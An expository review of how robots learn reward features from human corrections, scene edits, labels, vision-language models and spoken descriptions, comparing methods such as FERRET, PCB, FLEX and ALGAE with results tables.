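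The network needs inputs that make sense for both kinds of trace. FERRET's relational model describes each object by a vector, r, which contains:

- the hand's position relative to the object
- its distance from the object's centre and from the edge of the object's footprint
- the object's type, such as laptop or vase
- properties such as open, fragile or hot, for both the object and anything the robot is carrying

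Moving the hand 10 cm to the right changes its position relative to the laptop in the same way as moving the laptop 10 cm to the left, so the model can learn the same feature from either movement.

One small network, g, scores every object separately, and the model combines the scores:

φ = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r) / τ))

The sum runs over the objects, and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum. If the laptop scores 2 and the plate scores −1, the combined score is almost exactly 2, so the plate hardly counts. The softplus function makes the result positive, and the model then rescales it to between 0 and 1. The order and number of the objects don't matter.

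Ngui and colleagues also tested graph models, which have to learn the relations themselves. These represent the hand and each object's centre and eight corners as points in a network. Each point passes information to its neighbours about relative positions, types and properties. Because objects are also linked to each other, a graph model can represent an open cup next to a laptop, whereas the relational model represents only pairs of hand and object.

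The researchers built two versions, Graph and SoftGraph. Graph keeps relative positions at full size, which lets large or distant objects dominate. It may also use the table as a stand-in for absolute position. SoftGraph divides each relative position by its length plus a constant, so no input exceeds 1. With a constant of 20 cm, an object 5 cm away would give 0.2 and one 2 m away would give 0.91. This limits the influence of distant objects but weakens the signal from near ones.

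The three test scenarios were a laptop alone, a laptop beside a cup that didn't matter, and a laptop that the robot had to avoid only when carrying an open cup. The researchers provided all the traces.

| Scenario | Input | FERL | Relational model | Graph models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop alone | Robot traces | Learned it | Learned it | Learned it, though Graph needed more traces |
| Laptop alone | Scene edits | Found only small areas over the laptop | Learned it | Learned far too wide a zone |
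| Laptop beside a cup | Robot traces | Marked the area around both objects | Same error | Same error |
| Laptop beside a cup | Scene edits | Did not link the feature to the laptop | Came close to the true feature | Learned too wide a zone |
| Laptop, open cup only | Robot traces, with "no preference" traces for a closed cup | Learned one feature for both cups | Had more error with the closed cup than the graph models | Had almost no error with the closed cup |

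The laptop and cup scenario gives the clearest evidence for scene edits. With robot traces, every model learned to avoid the place where the two objects had stood. When the researchers instead moved the laptop during teaching, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop wherever it was.

FERL failed when given the same edits, so the edits alone were not enough. Ngui and colleagues attribute the failure to scene information missing from FERL's inputs. Another possible reason is that holding the robot's motion fixed introduces a new coincidence. FERL receives separate coordinates for the hand and the laptop, so if the hand follows the same path every time, the network can fit the edits using the laptop's coordinates alone. It could then learn that a laptop in the middle of the desk is bad wherever the hand is. The relational model avoids this because its designers built in the idea that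 relative position matters.

The comparison may also overstate the advantage of scene edits, because the robot traces appear to come from a single layout. Someone giving robot traces could have moved the cup and laptop apart between traces. The practical advantage of an edit is that it varies the layout without the person having to think of doing so.

An edit identifies the object that matters but not the reason, so the robot can't tell whether the owner is protecting laptops, electronics or anything fragile. The edit may also fail to show how much the preference matters. Ngui and colleagues suggest that stopping an edit exactly where the motion becomes acceptable could help the robot learn the feature's weight, but they have not tested this.

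### When the robot has the feature but not its context

In the open-cup scenario, "distance from the laptop" is the right feature, but its importance depends on what the robot is carrying. A robot may mistake this for a missing feature and ask for one, which doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose a robot can measure its closeness to the stove but has learned to ignore it because the stove was always off. One day the stove is hot, and someone pushes the arm away. The push changes closeness to the stove efficiently, so β̂ is high and the robot raises that feature's weight. The next day the stove is cold, but the robot still detours around it. The person pushes it back, and the weight falls. The robot can keep switching between the two behaviours without detecting that it lacks a feature for whether the stove is hot.

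If the robot does ask for a new feature, the person will probably teach closeness to the stove again. The robot then has two copies of the same feature, and their contribution to the cost is

θ₁Φ + θ₂Φ = (θ₁ + θ₂)Φ

No choice of weights makes this large for a hot stove and small for a cold one. A new feature would help only if its network received the stove's temperature as an input and the person taught the feature with the stove both on and off.

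Forsey-Smerek and colleagues change the existing feature instead, in a paper now titled *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*. A calibrated feature is a small network, φ′(φ(s), s), that takes the original feature's value and the whole state and returns an adjusted value between 0 and 1. For distance to the stove, the adjusted value should depend strongly on distance when the stove is hot and not at all when it is off. The reward uses the adjusted features, so its weights still describe general priorities, such as safety over efficiency, and the robot can reuse a calibrated feature when those priorities change.

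The robot learns the adjustment from answers to the two-state questions described earlier. "No difference" answers serve the same purpose as FERRET's "no preference" traces, and they count ten times as much as other answers in the training loss.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated people and a simulated JACO arm. The arm carried a block of varying weight, a cup that was more or less full, or a utensil of varying sharpness, near a stove of varying heat. They compared calibrated features with networks that had to learn the effects of context from general preferences between states. Both approaches received 100 answers if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. The robot then learned ten new rewards from a few more preferences. The table shows how often it ranked two states correctly after five of these preferences. Guessing would give 50%.

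| Object carried | What context affects | Calibrated features | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% |
| Block | All three features | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Cup | Stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Cup | All three features | 80.7% | 71.4% |
| Utensil | Stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Utensil | All three features | 79.3% | 75.4% |

Part of the advantage in the stove-distance rows comes from extra information. The researchers assumed that the person knew which feature depended on context, so all 100 questions were about that feature. When all three features depended on context, the extra information no longer gave an advantage, and the gap was between 4 and 9 percentage points.

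Calibrated features can be wrong too. In the simulations, some did not become flat when the stove was off or the cup was empty. With a full cup, the feature for laptop distance fell to low values across most of the workspace, whereas the true function is low everywhere except at the outer edge, farthest from the laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame the random choice of questions, which can miss important regions, and suggest using an approach like feature traces to collect denser data within one context. The method also relies on the person to recognize that context is the problem.

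### Can the robot test a feature before using it?

Features taught by novices did not reliably improve rewards built from scratch, so Bobu and colleagues asked how a robot could reject a bad feature. They proposed that the robot could test whether its enlarged list of features now explains the person's input, or show the person what it has learned, but they left both checks to future work.

To run the confidence check, the robot would recalculate β̂ for the original push. In the earlier example, a sideways push had a squared effort of 25, and a push with a squared effort of 4 would have had the same effect on height and tilt, so β̂ was 0.17. Suppose that after the robot adds a laptop feature, the smallest equivalent push has a squared effort of 24. Then β̂ rises to 7 / (2 × (25 − 24)) = 3.5, and the push looks sensible.

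If β̂ stays low, the robot has good reason to doubt the new feature, but a high β̂ is much weaker evidence that the feature is right. If the robot had learned "near the middle of the desk" while the laptop stood there, that feature would have the same values as "near the laptop" along the planned and corrected paths, so β̂ would again be 3.5. The person gives the traces right after the push and usually in the same scene, so a coincidence that misled the network probably affects the push as well. Adding even an irrelevant feature to the robot's list can also raise β̂.

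Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, show that a reward network can score well in its training setting even when it has learned the wrong feature. They trained reward networks on comparisons in which a simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red. The network ranked 98% of new comparisons correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. The drop was smaller for placing, from 100% to 83%, and negligible for pushing. When the networks learned from camera images, accuracy on the pulling task fell from 100% to 5%, so the network was almost always choosing by colour.

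These networks learned whole rewards, but from the same kind of ordered pairs that FERL uses. A robot that tested its laptop feature only on more pushes at the same desk could be just as confident in a wrong feature. It would learn more by testing the feature after someone had moved the laptop. But it is hard to know what to change without already knowing about the coincidence, and the researchers knew about the colour coincidence because they had created it.

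The method by Peng and colleagues comes closest to a working confidence check. It keeps proposing features until the robot's path is close enough to a demonstration. This can reject a feature that doesn't help, but it would accept a wrong feature that produces the demonstrated path.

### Can the person spot a bad feature?

The other check is to show the person the learned feature, and researchers have come closer to testing this one. Participants in the FERL study saw 3D maps of the features they had taught, but the researchers did not show them wrong features for comparison or use their judgements to reject a feature.

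Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did compare the original features with learned versions. Their 12 participants answered 100 questions about each of two features, distance from the stove and distance from a person. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature: the original and three trained on 25, 50 and 100 of their answers. A slider changed the context, such as the heat of the stove, and coloured points showed the feature's value at thousands of positions. Participants rated how well each version matched their preferences, on a scale from 4 to 28, and ranked the versions from 1 (best) to 4.

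| Version | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 answers | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 answers | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 answers | 22.7 | 1.8 |

People rated all three trained versions significantly higher than the original, so they could tell a feature that ignored context from one that took it into account. Their rankings were less clear. For distance from the stove, the original and the version trained on 25 answers had the same average rank, 3.1. The study has no independent measure of what each person wanted, so it can't show how often people would have accepted a bad feature.

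A map also shows only part of what a feature does. The slider changed one aspect of the context at a time and left the other at zero, so it would not have revealed a feature that wrongly depended on that other aspect. Similarly, on a map of the laptop feature drawn with the laptop in its usual place, "near the laptop" and "near the middle of the desk" would look identical.

The robot could show its planned path instead of a map. In the study by Merker and colleagues, some participants preferred this because it gave them a concrete movement to correct. One said it was easier to provide the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to teach from scratch. People may be able to reject a bad path without knowing which feature is at fault. The greater problem is that a wrong feature can produce a good path in the current layout.

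*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2025) offers some evidence that learning features from interventions helps in practice. When a user steps in, the robot learns a feature that describes its mistake and uses it to change its behaviour. In a study with 48 participants, adding these features improved the robot's performance on household tasks and users' ratings of workload and usability. This average improvement doesn't show whether users would notice an occasional wrong feature. As a simple check, the coffee-carrying robot could ask its owner to move the laptop, then show its new path before carrying any coffee. If the path still avoids the empty middle of the desk, the owner can see that the robot has learned the wrong feature.

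## How can a new concept be learned from raw sensor data?

Moving the laptop tests a learned feature only if the robot can detect the laptop's new position. The FERL experiments gave the network the objects' exact coordinates, but a robot in someone's home has only its sensor data. A depth camera, for example, produces a point cloud, which is a set of thousands of 3D points on the surfaces in its view.

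The robot could learn the feature from object poses (positions and orientations) that software estimates from the camera data. But Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, point out that even modern pose estimators struggle with unfamiliar or partly hidden objects. The robot could instead train a network directly on the point clouds. Other researchers had done this for relations between objects, but they used thousands of labelled examples, far more than an owner would be willing to give.

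Bobu and colleagues avoid this problem with Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), a method in which the person teaches in a simulator. They use "concept" to mean a feature that describes objects or their relations, such as "upright" or "near", on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One set of answers, two networks

A simulator stores the exact pose and size of every object, and can also generate the point cloud that a camera would record. The exact data are called privileged information, because the robot has them in training but not in use. PCB works as follows:

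1. The simulator creates scenes with two objects, an anchor that stays still and another object that can move. The person labels each scene 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't.
2. A small network learns the concept from these labels and the privileged information, which consists of the objects' poses, their relative pose and position, and their bounding boxes (the boxes that enclose them).
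3. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, and the small network labels them.
4. A second network, of a type designed for point clouds, learns the concept from the point clouds of those scenes and the small network's labels.
5. The robot uses only the second network.

An expert could label about 50 scenes a minute, so labelling all 80,000 by hand would take about 27 hours.

The method assumes that

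φ*(s) = φ_low(o_low) = φ_high(o_high)

where s is the full state of the scene, φ* is the person's concept, o_low is the privileged information and o_high is the point cloud. Both inputs describe the same scene, so a label for the scene applies to either. The assumption fails if the camera can't see enough. When something blocks the view of a pan's handle, scenes with the handle pointing in different directions can give the same point cloud but need different labels. Adding more simulated scenes would not solve this.

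Both networks learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss:

−[y log φ + (1 − y) log(1 − φ)]

Here y is the label and φ is the network's output. If the label is 1, an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.

Like feature traces, yes-or-no answers spare people from giving precise values, but they contain less information. A cup 5 cm from the laptop and one 15 cm away might both count as "near", and the labels don't show which is nearer. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the zone fits the person's labels best, so any gradual slope comes from the network's smoothness. A robot needs that slope to trade distance from the laptop against other features. In principle, a feature taught with traces could label the 80,000 scenes instead, since it too can be computed from exact positions.

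### Which questions to ask

In a label query, the robot arranges the scene and the person only answers yes or no. In a demonstration query, the person arranges the objects to show the concept, for example by putting a mug right beside a can, and then labels the scene. The expert took two minutes to answer 100 label queries and ten minutes to complete 100 demonstration queries.

In a feature query, the robot asks about the concept as a whole. Bobu and colleagues used three queries: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether it depends on the objects' absolute or relative poses, and whether their sizes matter. The robot uses the answers to remove inputs from the small network. For "upright", for instance, it can ignore the anchor. The three queries made learning considerably faster for all nine concepts in the experiments.

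Label queries are quick, but random scenes rarely show the concept. For seven of the nine concepts, there were on average only 8 positive scenes for every 100 negative ones, so a person labeling 50 scenes a minute would see fewer than four positive examples in that time. With demonstration queries, they could produce ten scenes a minute, which would give five positive examples if half were positive. Demonstration queries led to better concepts than the same number of random label queries, except for "near" and "forward", for which positive scenes are common.

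The robot can improve its label queries by choosing the scenes itself. It asks for 100 labels at a time and retrains the small network after each batch. Bobu and colleagues tried random scenes, scenes where the network's output was as close as possible to 0.5, and a mixture of the two. They also tested a version of each strategy in which some queries were slightly altered copies of scenes the person had already labelled positive, or negative if those were rarer.

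No strategy was best for every concept, but the mixture was the most consistent. This is probably because an early network may have missed whole regions where the concept applies, and asking only about scenes where its predictions are uncertain might never reveal them. The altered copies also helped, especially when there were few labels.

The small network could reach 80% accuracy after 500 well-chosen label queries, which take about ten minutes to answer. With demonstration and feature queries combined, performance stopped improving after 200 to 300 examples. Bobu and colleagues suggest that this combination might take less time overall, but at their expert's pace, 200 demonstration queries would take 20 minutes.

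### How well the robot learned nine concepts

The researchers wrote a formula for each concept and used it to answer the robot's questions, so no real people taught these concepts.

| Concept | When its value is high | Depends on object shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Above | The moving object is directly over the anchor | No |
| Above (bounding boxes) | The two boxes overlap when seen from above | No |
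| Near | The objects are close together, within 30 cm | No |
| Upright | The moving object is the right way up | Yes |
| Aligned horizontally | The objects point the same way, like a knife beside a fork | Yes |
| Aligned vertically | The objects' vertical axes are parallel | Yes |
| Forward | The moving object lies in the direction the anchor faces | Yes |
| Front | As for "forward", but only within 45° of that direction | Yes |
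| Top | The moving object is at the anchor's own top, such as a kettle's lid | Yes |

The 20,000 test scenes for each concept were half positive and half negative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After 500 label queries, PCB's second network classified at least 80% of the test scenes correctly for most concepts. For comparison, the researchers trained the same type of network directly on the point clouds of the scenes the simulated person had labelled. This comparison network eventually reached about 70% on the three concepts that don't depend on shape, but did no better than chance on the other six. Giving it the scenes PCB had selected helped only with the three easier concepts.

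The six harder concepts show what the privileged information contributes. The small network needs only one angle from a mug's pose to determine whether the mug is upright. That angle indicates uprightness because the researchers had aligned their 3D models beforehand, so the same axis pointed to the top of every mug, bowl and teapot. A network that receives only point clouds must identify the top from the shape, across many different objects and camera positions. The alignment therefore supplied knowledge that the person's 500 answers alone could not have provided.

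Bobu and colleagues also tested whether the robot could act on a concept. They took 1,000 scenes in which the concept did not apply and moved the object to wherever the second network's output was highest. For most concepts, more than half of the new placements satisfied the true formula. With the directly trained network, the share was barely above 10% for several concepts.

These results are much lower than 80%, partly because good placements are rarer in practice than in the balanced test. Suppose there are 8 good placements for every 100 bad ones, and the network misclassifies 20% of each. It would accept 6.4 good placements and 20 bad ones, so only 24% of the placements it accepts would be good. Choosing the highest-scoring placement should improve on this, but it can also lead the robot to a bad placement that the network scores highly.

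To imitate human mistakes, the researchers flipped some of the answers at random. The small network tolerated error rates of 1% to 10%, but a rate of 25% severely reduced its accuracy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not make mistakes at random. Someone might think the "front" of a teapot is whichever side faces the camera. The small network would learn this misunderstanding and repeat it in the 80,000 labels. The main comparison also used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

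### Trials on a real arm

The researchers then used the learned concepts on a Franka arm with a depth camera. A user chose a concept and two objects, and separate software picked out the objects' points. The robot searched for the placement with the highest concept value, minus a small penalty for rotating the object. It then grasped the object and moved it there.

The robot found good placements for real objects it had not seen before, but Bobu and colleagues give no success rate. The software could fail to separate the objects when large parts of them were out of view. The moved object also sometimes hit the anchor because the search did not account for collisions.

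In these trials the user told the robot which concept to use. PCB cannot detect when a concept is missing, so the robot would need something like FERL's confidence estimate to decide when to start asking questions. PCB also needs a simulator that includes the properties the concept depends on. Poses and bounding boxes are enough for "near", but not for "hot" or "fragile". Adding properties would give the small network more inputs, so it might need more answers.

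*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) collects similar information without a simulator. While teaching, the person attaches physical markers to the objects that matter and explains the task in words. The robot uses the marker positions and the explanation to learn which parts of its camera images are relevant. It no longer needs the markers after training. This helps with coincidences like the one described earlier. When a bowl always stood next to the cup in the demonstrations, existing methods could learn to look for the bowl, and failed when someone removed it. In a user study with equal teaching time, robots trained with markers and explanations performed better. However, the robot learns which actions to take, not a feature that it could weigh against others.

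### Pretrained models as labellers

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take both images and text, can answer a yes-or-no question about a picture without training on the concept involved. They can therefore give most of the answers that PCB would otherwise need from a person.

In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 images from a robot's camera and a list of concepts such as "bread inside microwave". GPT-5.1 marked each concept as true or false, and a small network learned from these labels. People labelled no images for these concepts, but they reviewed the list and removed concepts that were ambiguous or not visible. The robot then ran without GPT-5.1, using a decision tree to choose its next action from the concept values.

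In a task with a cold drink, the robot completed an average of 95% of the steps before its first wrong choice, compared with 20% when a VLM chose the actions directly. On a coffee-making task with subtler visual cues, the figures were 37% and 5%. Wen and colleagues warn that a VLM's labels may be unreliable for subtle states and complex spatial relations.

A VLM's labels reflect what a phrase usually means, but a robot's owner may mean something else by it. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) studied concepts that people disagree about, such as "gourmet tuna". An earlier method required users to spend 30 minutes labeling about 2,000 images. In the new system, the user describes the concept and labels only 100 images, which serve as a check. Language and vision models label the rest, and a small classifier learns from their labels. This work was not about robots,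 but "too close to my laptop" is a similarly personal concept.

About two minutes of labeling at the PCB expert's pace would produce 100 labels, enough for a rough check. If the model agreed with the owner on 90 of 100 randomly chosen scenes, its true rate of agreement would probably be between 83% and 94%.

Some systems query a VLM while the robot is working instead of using a small network. In *TANDEM* (2026), a new yes-or-no concept is a name and a definition, such as "x is open", and a VLM checks whether it holds in the current image. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, had a VLM propose concepts from a few human demonstrations, then kept those useful for planning. With six demonstrations of cleaning and ten of making juice, a Spot robot produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning tests and 10 of the 15 juice tests.

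All the failures in those tests happened because the VLM misjudged a concept. Similarly, in the Franka experiment in *SkillWrapper* (2025), errors on two related concepts, "holding" and "gripper empty", caused every planning failure, since one wrong answer can ruin a plan that depends on it.

These answers are also hard to use in a reward function because, to compare paths, the robot has to score positions that the arm has not yet reached, and the camera has no pictures of those. PCB can score them by shifting the object's points within the point cloud. A VLM can detect from the current photograph that the cup is near the laptop, but the robot would need a way to generate realistic images of future positions before it could use the VLM to compare paths.

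### How far can the robot trust these labels?

VLMs have improved quickly as labellers. In *LICORICE* (2024), an agent using labels from GPT-4o earned more than 80% of the maximum reward in two simple simulated environments, but less than 25% in three others. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on spatial questions about simulated household scenes. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.1% of the single-image questions correctly, and the best open-weight model answered 51.8%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

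An error rate of about 18% is between the 10% that PCB's small network tolerated and the 25% that did serious damage. The comparison is rough, because four-option questions differ from yes-or-no labels and a VLM's errors are unlikely to be random. For example, if a model consistently misjudges depth, asking it about more images will not correct the concept.

*EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N et al., 2026) found signs of such consistent errors. The study compared models' lists of the spatial relations between objects in simulated scenes with the simulator's data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.57 with a fixed camera and 0.38 with a camera on the robot's wrist, where 1 is a perfect list. Across models, left and right were easiest, while depth, support and containment were harder.

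These scores may make the models look worse than they are. The images were only 128 pixels wide, and the labels defined "left" and "in front" by the simulator's axes instead of the camera's view. Only one relation counted as correct for each pair of objects, so if a bowl was both to the left of a plate and in front of it, one of those answers was marked wrong.

One way to get better labels is to give the VLM information that the robot won't have, as PCB does for its small network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Orient Anything*, found that the VLMs of the time were poor at judging which way an object faced from one picture, but could pick out the front of a 3D model when shown several views side by side. They then rendered the 3D models from random angles to get 2 million images with exact orientation labels, and trained a specialized network on them. Combined with a language model,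 this network solved 51.5% of their orientation problems, compared with about 33% for the best VLM they tested.

*SoFar* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2025) extended this to directions that people can name, such as the "top" of a bottle or the "handle" of a cup. GPT-4o labelled more than 350,000 3D models, and its direction labels were 97.1% accurate on a sample of 208 that people checked. A network trained on these labels takes an object's point cloud and a phrase, and returns the direction the phrase describes.

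With such a network, a robot could compute "upright" as the angle between the direction a cup's top points and the vertical, without asking the owner for labels. The robot could also rotate that direction to score a pose the cup has not reached yet. The owner would still have to show or tell the robot how far the cup may tilt.

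## Can people add features by describing them in words?

An owner who pushes a cup away from a laptop might also say, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The push shows the robot how to move, but not whether the owner was worried about the laptop, the plate beside it or their own lap. The sentence makes clear that the worry is a spill on the laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* proposes a method called FLEX, in which people specify the features in words and the robot learns from demonstrations how much each feature counts.

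Research on how people teach each other partly supports this. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), learners played a game in which they collected objects worth different numbers of points depending on their colour and shape. After each round, a teacher either sent chat messages or demonstrated by playing the same round. When teachers could see the colours and shapes, learners did about equally well with chat (100 points on average) and demonstrations (98). Chat also conveyed finer rules, since only the learners taught by chat gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape, such as pink circles. Other teachers saw the point values but not the colours and shapes. Their learners averaged 105 points with demonstrations but only 59 with chat, the same as players without a teacher. Similarly, a robot can use a sentence only if it can detect what the sentence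 is about.

### How a sentence becomes a function

FLEX turns a sentence into a feature by querying a language model, GPT-4o, twice. The first prompt contains the task, the person's corrections, the names of the robot's existing features and a list of the objects in the scene. The list gives each object's position and a few properties, such as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop. The model returns the name of one feature that the robot could compute, such as distance to the laptop.

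The second prompt asks for Python code that computes this feature along a path. It provides a function that looks up the positions of all objects with a given property, and a sample feature for distance to a book. If the model follows the sample, the laptop feature in each state is

φ(s) = max(0.4 − d, 0)

where d is the horizontal distance in metres from the robot's hand to the laptop. The FERL researchers wrote almost the same formula by hand, with 0.3 in place of 0.4. The sentence about spilling coffee contains no distance, so the 40 cm comes from the sample code. An owner who wants more room has to say so or show it, for instance with a feature trace.

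When several objects match a description, the sample code averages over them, so adding objects can weaken a penalty the robot has already learned. Suppose the robot learns a weight for closeness to electronic devices while the laptop is the only device on the desk. If the owner then puts three phones at the far end, the penalty for carrying coffee over the laptop falls to a quarter of what it was. New demonstrations could correct the weight, but the owner has no reason to give them until the robot takes a worse path.

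### Finding a feature by comparing two paths

In ALGAE, the 2024 method by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4o adds the missing features, so the person doesn't have to describe anything. If the robot's best path is too far from the demonstration, its current features don't explain what the person did. GPT-4o then receives the demonstration, labelled correct, and the robot's path, labelled incorrect, along with a description of the scene and the robot's current features. It adds one feature at a time until the two paths are close enough.

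The model can see what the current reward gets wrong from the robot's own path, which is easier to interpret than a list of weights. On the simulated JACO arm, each path was a table of 21 states with 97 numbers per state. Adding one feature at a time keeps the feature list short, which matters because each irrelevant feature is another way for inverse reinforcement learning to fit the demonstrations with the wrong reward.

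Peng and colleagues tested this by comparing ALGAE with a simpler method. In the simpler method, the model lists all the features it considers relevant before seeing a demonstration, and IRL then sets their weights. In three small grid worlds, where the robot had to avoid a stove, avoid lava or reach water, ALGAE scored 0.99 to 1.00 after the goal or the important object had moved. The simpler method scored 0.77 to 0.90, and random paths scored 0.53 to 0.62. The model tended to list many irrelevant features when it had no demonstration to explain.

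On the arm, the results depended on the feature. When the goal moved, ALGAE scored 0.90 for avoiding the laptop, compared with 0.53 for the simpler method and 0.63 for a language model that wrote the whole reward, including its weights. For keeping away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the model that wrote the whole reward scored 0.67. The pattern was the same when the researchers moved the laptop or the person. Each score is an average of three runs, with a standard error of up to 0.12.

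ALGAE could also recover two missing features one after the other, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup, and its score rose as it found them. The researchers then tested it on a Spot robot in a cluttered room, with three demonstrations for each of three tasks. In one task, the robot had to keep a wet rag away from a textbook while carrying it. ALGAE outperformed the model that wrote the whole reward by more here than in simulation, because that model included the robot's position relative to every object in the room in its reward.

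### Adding, broadening and removing features

ALGAE can only add features. But a list can also contain a feature that doesn't matter, or one that is too narrow, such as distance to the laptop when the owner cares about all electronic devices. FLEX has an operation for each of these faults and applies them in a fixed order after every correction:

1. **ADD.** The language model makes a yes-or-no judgment of whether the existing features cover what the person said. If they don't, it proposes one new feature and writes the code.
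2. **GENERALIZE.** The model infers the purpose of the correction, such as protecting electronics from liquid. It then goes through the features and broadens any that serve this purpose, using the properties in the object list. The laptop and the phone are both "metal" and "electronic", for example, but only "electronic" fits the purpose. The broader feature replaces the narrow one.
3. **MASK.** The model considers each feature separately and returns 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it.

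The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations and plans a new path.

ADD runs first so that the other two operations also apply to the new feature. If GENERALIZE ran before it, a new laptop feature would stay narrow until the next correction. MASK runs last so that it filters the features in their final form. If someone complained about a phone, an earlier MASK might delete the laptop feature as irrelevant before GENERALIZE could broaden it to electronics. Other orders would need repeated passes to reach a consistent list.

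The researchers tested FLEX in seven navigation scenarios on a 9-by-9 grid, each needing a different combination of edits. They compared it with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and only removes them, and with prompting the model once for a complete new list. A score of 1 means the robot took the best path, and 0 means it took the worst.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Removing only | Single prompt | FLEX |
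|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The methods differed most clearly in the scenario that needed only generalizing. The robot had learned to avoid the stove but also had to avoid a kettle, and none of the other methods handled this reliably. Removing features mattered less when it was the only edit needed. ALGAE can't remove features and still scored 0.95, presumably because IRL can give a single irrelevant feature a small weight.

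The model also has to guess how broad a feature should be, because the correction alone can't determine it. In the kitchen version, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove," but the researchers counted "stove" as the right feature in three scenarios and "heat source" in the other four. FLEX did well because the model's guesses suited the rewards the researchers had defined, but a real owner who mentions the stove might mean only the stove.

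The researchers ran each operation separately 105 times to measure how often the model makes mistakes. ADD gave the wrong result in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one error. The scores in the table are higher than that might suggest, probably because many errors do little harm. For example, MASK can remove an unnecessary feature that ADD has just introduced.

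### Five corrections in a row

In a home, features accumulate over weeks of corrections, and a feature that helped one day can cause trouble the next. The researchers imitated this with sequences of five corrections on a simulated Franka arm, changing the objects on the table each time. The coffee sequence went like this:

1. The only object is a bowl. The person wrongly thinks that it matters and says, "Go near the bowl." The robot adds a bowl feature.
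2. A laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill on it. The robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so one feature pulls the cup in while the other pushes it away. The person tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and the robot removes that feature.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the person is satisfied, but the robot has no feature for the phone.
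5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The person objects, and the robot broadens "laptop" to "electronic devices".

The other two sequences involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. On average across all three sequences, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring highly on both earlier and later stages. It probably did so by broadening the laptop feature at the second stage, before the phone became a problem. The other methods needed more corrections, and their scores fell as irrelevant features built up.

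The fourth stage is another example of the earlier problem, where a wrong feature produces a good path until someone changes the layout.

### What the 12 participants did

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, each typed five corrections for FLEX, five for ALGAE and five for the method that only removes features. The robot updated its reward after every correction. On seven-point scales, participants rated FLEX significantly above ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and not disturbing things that were already right (p = 0.047). They also rated FLEX significantly above the removal method for understanding what they wanted (p = 0.031). Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

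The researchers defined the preference for each task and showed participants a goal path next to the robot's current path. Participants described how the two paths differed rather than expressing preferences of their own. This could have made the descriptions easier to give, since an owner at home has no ideal path to compare with. It could also have made them harder, because participants had to guess the reason for the goal path, while an owner knows why they are complaining.

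The participants also watched simulated robots, because some of the other methods produced erratic movements that might have been dangerous. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. So the participants' ordinary, imprecise sentences were enough to identify the features. But as in the FERL study with novices, an expert provided the data for the weights.

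### Reusing and filtering features

A robot can also apply its reward to new objects without rewriting its features. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to compare demonstrations with paths the person would not want and summarize the person's intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters modelling clay, the model decides whether clay serves that intent. If so, the robot treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush from the demonstrations and applies the same reward.

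The intent matters because appearance and wording can mislead. An image-based measure can match a paintbrush with a broomstick, and a text-based one can match it with a toothbrush. In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than the other methods at predicting which of two paths a person would prefer. Its success rate was 20% higher than the next best method's on packing and storage tasks, and 7% higher on two simpler tasks. But the model sometimes infers an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and GIFT has no way to represent uncertainty about that intent.

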